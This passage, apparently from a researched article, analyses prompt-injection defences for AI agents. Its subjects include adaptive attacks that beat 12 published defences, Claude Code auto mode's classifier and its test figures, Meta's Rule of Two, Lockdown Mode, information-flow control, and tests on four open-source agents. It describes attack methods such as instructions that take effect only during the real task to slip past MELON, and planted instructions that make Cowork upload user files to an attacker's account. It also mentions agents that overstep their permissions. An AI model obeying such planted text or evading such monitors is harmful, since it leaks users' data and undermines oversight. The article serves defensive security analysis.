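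A spy agency that wants one official's mail cares less about cost and can afford to develop a new method. It would also have good reason to keep the method secret, so the vendor would have no report to act on.

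## Limiting what one flaw can reach, 2025 to 2026

A vendor can't patch a flaw that a spy agency keeps secret, so AI applications also need protection against attacks that nobody has reported. Developers have tried to make attacks fail more often, by training the model to ignore planted instructions or by adding a second program to catch them. They have also tried to limit what a successful attack can reach. In the formula for an attacker's gain, G = p × V × N − C, the first approach lowers p, the chance that an attack works, and the second lowers V, the value of what it reaches.

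### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence by running a fixed list of known attacks against it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that this is misleading, because a real attacker will study the defence and keep changing the attack until it works. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 published defences this way. Two are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten mainly target prompt injection.

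The team's main automated attack on agents is a loop. A language model writes text to plant, a program runs the defended agent on it, and a second model scores how close the attempt came to success. The first model then uses earlier attempts and their scores to write new ones, for up to 800 tries. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles mail, calendars, chat and travel bookings.

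The table shows results for some of the defences. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with the defence in place.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attacks that worked on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (markers separate trusted from untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
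| PIGuard (a filter that looks for injections) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (runs each task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack even with no added defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to planted text. The attacking model got around this by writing instructions that took effect only during the user's real task.

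The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attack tried, at least one person succeeded in each, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. Some defences seemed to do nothing. Participants fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.8% of their attempts without the Spotlighting defence and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting clearly didn't stop them, but it probably didn't make the model weaker either, since participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge.

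Unlike a stranger sending an email, these attackers could see how the agent responded to each attempt. But anyone can subscribe to the same assistant and practise on their own account before attacking someone else's.

Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack could not succeed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such designs suit only some tasks. Five of the team had also worked on CaMeL, the best known of these designs, so they had some interest in showing that other approaches fail. Their results are still strong evidence against relying on filters and training alone.

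### How small failure rates add up

An attacker who keeps trying may get past a defence that stops 99% of attacks. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to about 63%.

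In the contest, participants' attempts against one version of GPT-5 Mini succeeded 0.2% of the time, with or without a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. At that rate, an attacker would need about 350 independent attempts to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent. A filter that blocks one message will probably block a near copy, so repetition is less useful than the formula suggests. But an attacker who learns from each failure does better than one who sends messages at random. A hundred strange emails may also alert the victim or the vendor, though an attacker who practises on his own account needs to send the victim only the one that worked.

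Willison concludes that in application security "99% is a failing grade". His argument is most convincing when an attacker wants one particular victim and can try repeatedly. A criminal who sends one message to each of 10,000 people would also get about 100 successes at a 1% rate, but whether this is profitable depends on what each success is worth.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic claims much lower failure rates for Claude Code. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each proposed action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. A separate check scans web pages, files and tool results for planted instructions and warns the model about them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

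Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) describes several tests. Outside organisations ran some of them, but Anthropic paid for or took part in all of them.

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly dangerous command swapped into one permission request | A research vendor, with 1,053 paid testers | Testers refused 143 (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) |
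| Synthetic attacks inserted into records of coding sessions | Apollo Research, a British AI safety company | Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic changed the classifier |
| 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, each tried ten times | Trajectory Labs | No successes against three Claude models in auto mode |
| Real sessions already flagged for review | Anthropic, with a model as grader | Serious unintended harm in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones |

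In the first test, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, 110 commands got past both. Adding the testers' review of every command to auto mode would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

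The comparison with human approval is fairer than it may seem, because many users had already stopped checking commands, and auto mode adds a check for them. By June 2026, 62% of users had either told Claude Code to stop asking about commands or used a mode that skips all permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

The injection test produced Anthropic's most impressive figure and needs the most care. The number 720 counts attempts against each model (72 scenarios times ten), not 720 different attacks. Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, the highest rate consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level solves:

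(1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05

This gives an upper bound p of about 0.42%. But ten runs of the same scenario may all fail for the same reason. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound rises to about 4.1%. Over 100 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate and a 98% chance at the higher rate. The true rate may be far below either bound, but this test can't show that.

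Both bounds also apply only to attacks like the ones tested. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode or to the models in the test. The attacks were new to those models, which is better than reusing a public list, but the test lacked the adaptive attacker that Nasr and colleagues call for in their paper. Carlini, that paper's second author, contributed to Anthropic's post.

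The test also shows little about what auto mode adds, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with all permission checks turned off. If that average covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts, which auto mode reduced to zero. The results for OpenAI's competing product, Codex, are better evidence that a second check helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of that reviewer, which could change the result.

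Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. But he objects that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also doubts that it could stop the malicious package he imagined. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can cause harm.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside evaluation, tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go. It found a miss rate significantly above the 17% that Anthropic had reported for real use, partly because auto mode did not monitor edits to files. The study covered agents that overstep, not attackers, but an attacker could exploit the same gap.

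### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Vendors also use fixed rules that don't require a model to recognise an attack. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) lists asking for user confirmation, cleaning web addresses and limiting which tools an agent may use in sequence. Google can change these rules through a settings update, which is faster than retraining a model. Google also trains its models and filters against new attacks, but Gavish writes that indirect injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

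In October 2025, Meta proposed a simple rule for deciding which abilities an agent may combine. The Agents Rule of Two, which adapts Chromium's Rule of 2, allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

A mail assistant that follows the rule could read every message and show the user a plain-text summary, but it couldn't send replies or load images. A second assistant could send messages based on the user's own notes as long as it never read incoming mail. A third could browse the web and fill in forms as long as its browser held no logins or personal files.

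The third property covers sabotage as well as theft, so the rule is broader than the lethal trifecta. Some permitted pairs can still cause harm, though. The web agent with no private data could post abuse or order unwanted goods if a page contained instructions to do so.

The rule depends on each session starting fresh, which stored memory can prevent. Suppose an assistant reads a hostile web page on Monday and saves a note from it. On Tuesday, it opens the mailbox and sends a message without visiting any website. Monday's note still brings untrustworthy input into Tuesday's session. A developer applying the rule would have to count memory as untrustworthy input unless the application records where each note came from.

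If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval. The results from Anthropic's testers suggest that this exception could remove much of the rule's benefit, especially in products that ask for approval dozens of times a day.

### Permissions for one task at a time

A connected assistant usually has the same access all day, whatever the user asks it to do. It could instead receive only the permissions each task needs and lose them when the task ends. Operating systems have long done something similar by letting an ordinary user take on administrator rights for a single command. Stanley and colleagues describe Miniscope, a system that works out the smallest set of account permissions for a task and asks the user to approve it, either once or permanently.

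Short-lived permissions work best against theft that the attacker exploits later. If a key expires after 15 minutes, a thief who collects it in a batch and tests it that evening will find that it no longer works. Short-lived permissions are less useful when an attacker controls the agent while it is working, because the attacker can use them before they expire.

Temporary permissions also do little against an attack that arrives through the data the task needs. Suppose an assistant can open the mailbox only when its user asks for a summary. A hostile email can sit unread for days and still reach the model when the assistant opens the mailbox. Limiting which messages the assistant can read helps more. A summary of today's mail requires only today's messages, so a connector that can search only the current day would keep older mail out of reach.

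### Lockdown Mode and approved domains

In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode to personal ChatGPT accounts. The mode targets the last step of a data theft by limiting outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted by Willison, it does not keep prompt injections out of the material ChatGPT reads, so an instruction in an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong.

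Willison likes the design because fixed code enforces the limit, so text that manipulates the model can't remove it. He also points out that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect users well against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" and recommended it for people at higher risk because of who they are or what data they handle. Turning it on disables some of ChatGPT's functions. Most users will presumably leave it off, including some who don't know that anyone would target them.

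An application can keep more of its functions by allowing requests to a list of approved domains, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak showed that data can still leave through an approved domain. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic launched in January 2026, could by default send web requests only to domains on such a list. The list included the domain of Anthropic's API, which other programs use to access Claude.

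PromptArmor found that an attacker could steal files from Cowork users through Anthropic's API, which lets customers upload files to their own accounts. Planted instructions gave Cowork a key for the attacker's account, and Cowork uploaded the user's files there. The attacker could then retrieve them from Anthropic.

The list limited which company could receive the files, but not which customer's account they went to. Many large services have this problem, because anyone can open an account with a file host, a code host or a cloud provider. To fix it, the sandbox would have to check the account as well as the domain, for example by rejecting any request that carries a key other than the user's. This is more work to build than a list of domains, and each approved service would need its own version.

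### Following private data through a task

Information-flow control goes further by keeping track of what is in each request as well as where it is going. As in the taint tracking that some early browsers tried, the software labels private data and carries the labels along as the agent uses it. Let L(x) be the set of private items that may have influenced a piece of data x. When the agent combines x and y into z, the labels combine too:

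L(z) = L(x) ∪ L(y)

Let P(r) be the set of items that the user allows recipient r to see. The software lets the agent send z to r only if every label on z is in that set:

L(z) ⊆ P(r)

Suppose an agent is booking a taxi to a hotel. It takes the address from the hotel's email and adds the user's phone number, so the booking carries two labels, both of which the user allows the taxi company to see. If a planted instruction makes the agent add the user's salary, the booking gets a third label, "salary letter". The software then stops the request because that label isn't in the permitted set, regardless of how persuasive the instruction was or whether the model noticed it.

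GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), the system that Stanley and colleagues built to protect data between tasks, also works this way within a task. Public annotations specify who learns what from each tool. Sending an email, for example, reveals its text to both the recipient and the mail provider. When a request would show an item to someone new, GAAP prompts the user and saves the answer, so it needs to prompt less often over time. Each prompt names the data and the recipient, which probably makes it easier to answer sensibly than a request to approve a command.

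GAAP blocked every data theft in its developers' tests, including some that succeeded against other advanced systems. It reduced the share of tasks completed by up to 10%. Users also have to change how they write requests, because GAAP can't protect private data typed into a prompt. Someone asking about voting rights, for example, would write "my age" and let the system look it up.

Labels can spread too far. Once a model has read a whole mailbox, its output might contain something from any message, so a cautious system must attach every message's labels to the model's next sentence. CaMeL avoids much of this by having a model write the whole plan as a program before it sees any untrusted data. A malicious email can then change a value in the program but can't add a step. This approach fails when the user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, because the model can't write that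 plan before reading the email. GAAP lets the agent revise its plan and limits the spread of labels by choosing which results go back to the model.

Coding agents are harder to protect this way. GAAP relies on tools with known inputs and outputs, but a coding agent may write a new script for each job, and that script won't have been annotated. Even for personal assistants, the guarantee depends on accurate annotations and precisely named recipients. In the Cowork attack, a label system that treated "Anthropic" as a single recipient would have let the files through if the user had already approved sending them to Anthropic.

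### Four agents tested like operating systems

Operating systems have dealt with untrustworthy users for decades. The kernel, the most privileged part of the system, checks what each program may do, so the system doesn't rely on users to recognise every trick. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents by treating the language model as the untrusted user and the software around it as the kernel.

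In May 2026, researchers tested four open-source agents that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw is the original and has the most features. IronClaw is a rewrite that prioritizes security, Nanobot has a small codebase, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox made by Nvidia. The researchers tried 16 attacks on each agent, up to three times per attack. They reset the machine after every test and used a monitor inside the operating system to record what the agent actually did.

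The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

| Protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox around the agent or its tools | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
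| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protected logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxes made the clearest difference. OpenClaw, which doesn't use one by default, let an attacker change its code and settings and read passwords stored on the computer. NemoClaw runs the same agent in a sandbox and blocked four of the five attacks of this kind. But a sandbox around the whole agent doesn't protect the data users give the agent. NemoClaw blocked none of the attacks on the separation between users, because their data was together inside the sandbox.

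None of the four agents prevented one user from extracting another user's secrets or from making the agent message a stranger. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context, with no equivalent of the separate memory that an operating system gives each program. The researchers suggest giving each tool call only the data it needs, much as Chrome gives each site its own process.

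These results don't show how easily a stranger could take over an agent by email. In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was someone the agent already accepted messages from, and the other five used a malicious skill. The researchers also assumed that the model would obey, and mostly used one that did.

When the researchers switched OpenClaw to GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked without changes, so their claim that the choice of model made little difference to many attacks seems too strong for that agent. To save money, they did not rewrite the failed attacks, some of which would probably have worked with more effort. The number that worked against IronClaw fell only from seven to six. Its sandbox blocked the same four attacks with every model they tried, as one would expect of a limit enforced by code.

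Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Nanobot leaves its sandbox off by default so that it also runs on Windows and Macs. The researchers turned the sandbox on for their tests, so users who keep the default settings have less protection than the table shows.

### Removing one permission at a time

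The earlier example of an assistant worth $200 to an attacker shows how much each permission adds to the damage an attack can do. The attack still costs $20,000 and works on 2% of 10,000 people. The table shows the effect of removing each permission separately, then two together.

| Permission removed | V | G | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Calendar | $190 | $18,000 | Help with scheduling and clashes |
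| Drive | $150 | $10,000 | Answers based on the user's own documents |
| Code | $150 | $10,000 | Help with programming, which many users never ask for |
| Mailbox | $110 | $2,000 | Mail summaries and drafted replies |
| Mailbox and code | $60 | −$8,000 | Everything except help with files and the calendar |

Removing the calendar isn't worthwhile, since the user loses a convenient feature and the attacker is hardly affected. Someone who doesn't program loses nothing when access to code is removed. The mailbox is the hardest case because it is the most valuable to both the user and the attacker. It is worth even more to an attacker who can use it to reset passwords, which added $60 in the earlier calculation. With that included, the attacker gains $32,000, and removing the mailbox reduces this to $2,000.

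Narrowing the permission may be better than removing it. Suppose the assistant can read only today's messages, and these are worth $5 to the attacker instead of $90. The user still gets the daily summary but can't ask about an old invoice. If we ignore password resets, V falls to $115 and G to $3,000, almost as low as with no mailbox access.

But a reset message is always new, so the date limit doesn't keep it from the attacker. Adding back the $60 raises G to $15,000. The connector would also have to withhold login codes and reset links, so the user would have to open the mailbox to find them.

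The user could instead keep all four permissions and stop the assistant from sending anything out. If this blocks every way for data to leave, the attacker can't steal any, so V is zero for a thief, who loses the full $20,000 cost of the attack. The user then has to press send on every reply and do without images in answers. An attacker could still make the assistant delete files or give false advice, unless the assistant also loses the ability to make changes.

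Lowering p can make a mass attack unprofitable too. If the attack worked on only 0.42% of people, the lower of the two bounds from the injection test, a criminal targeting the fully connected assistant would lose about $11,600. The same success rate does much less to stop a spy who wants one person's mail and can try 100 times, since he would have about a one in three chance of getting it. If that person's assistant has no access to the mailbox, more attempts won't help the spy unless he finds a bug in the code that enforces the limit.
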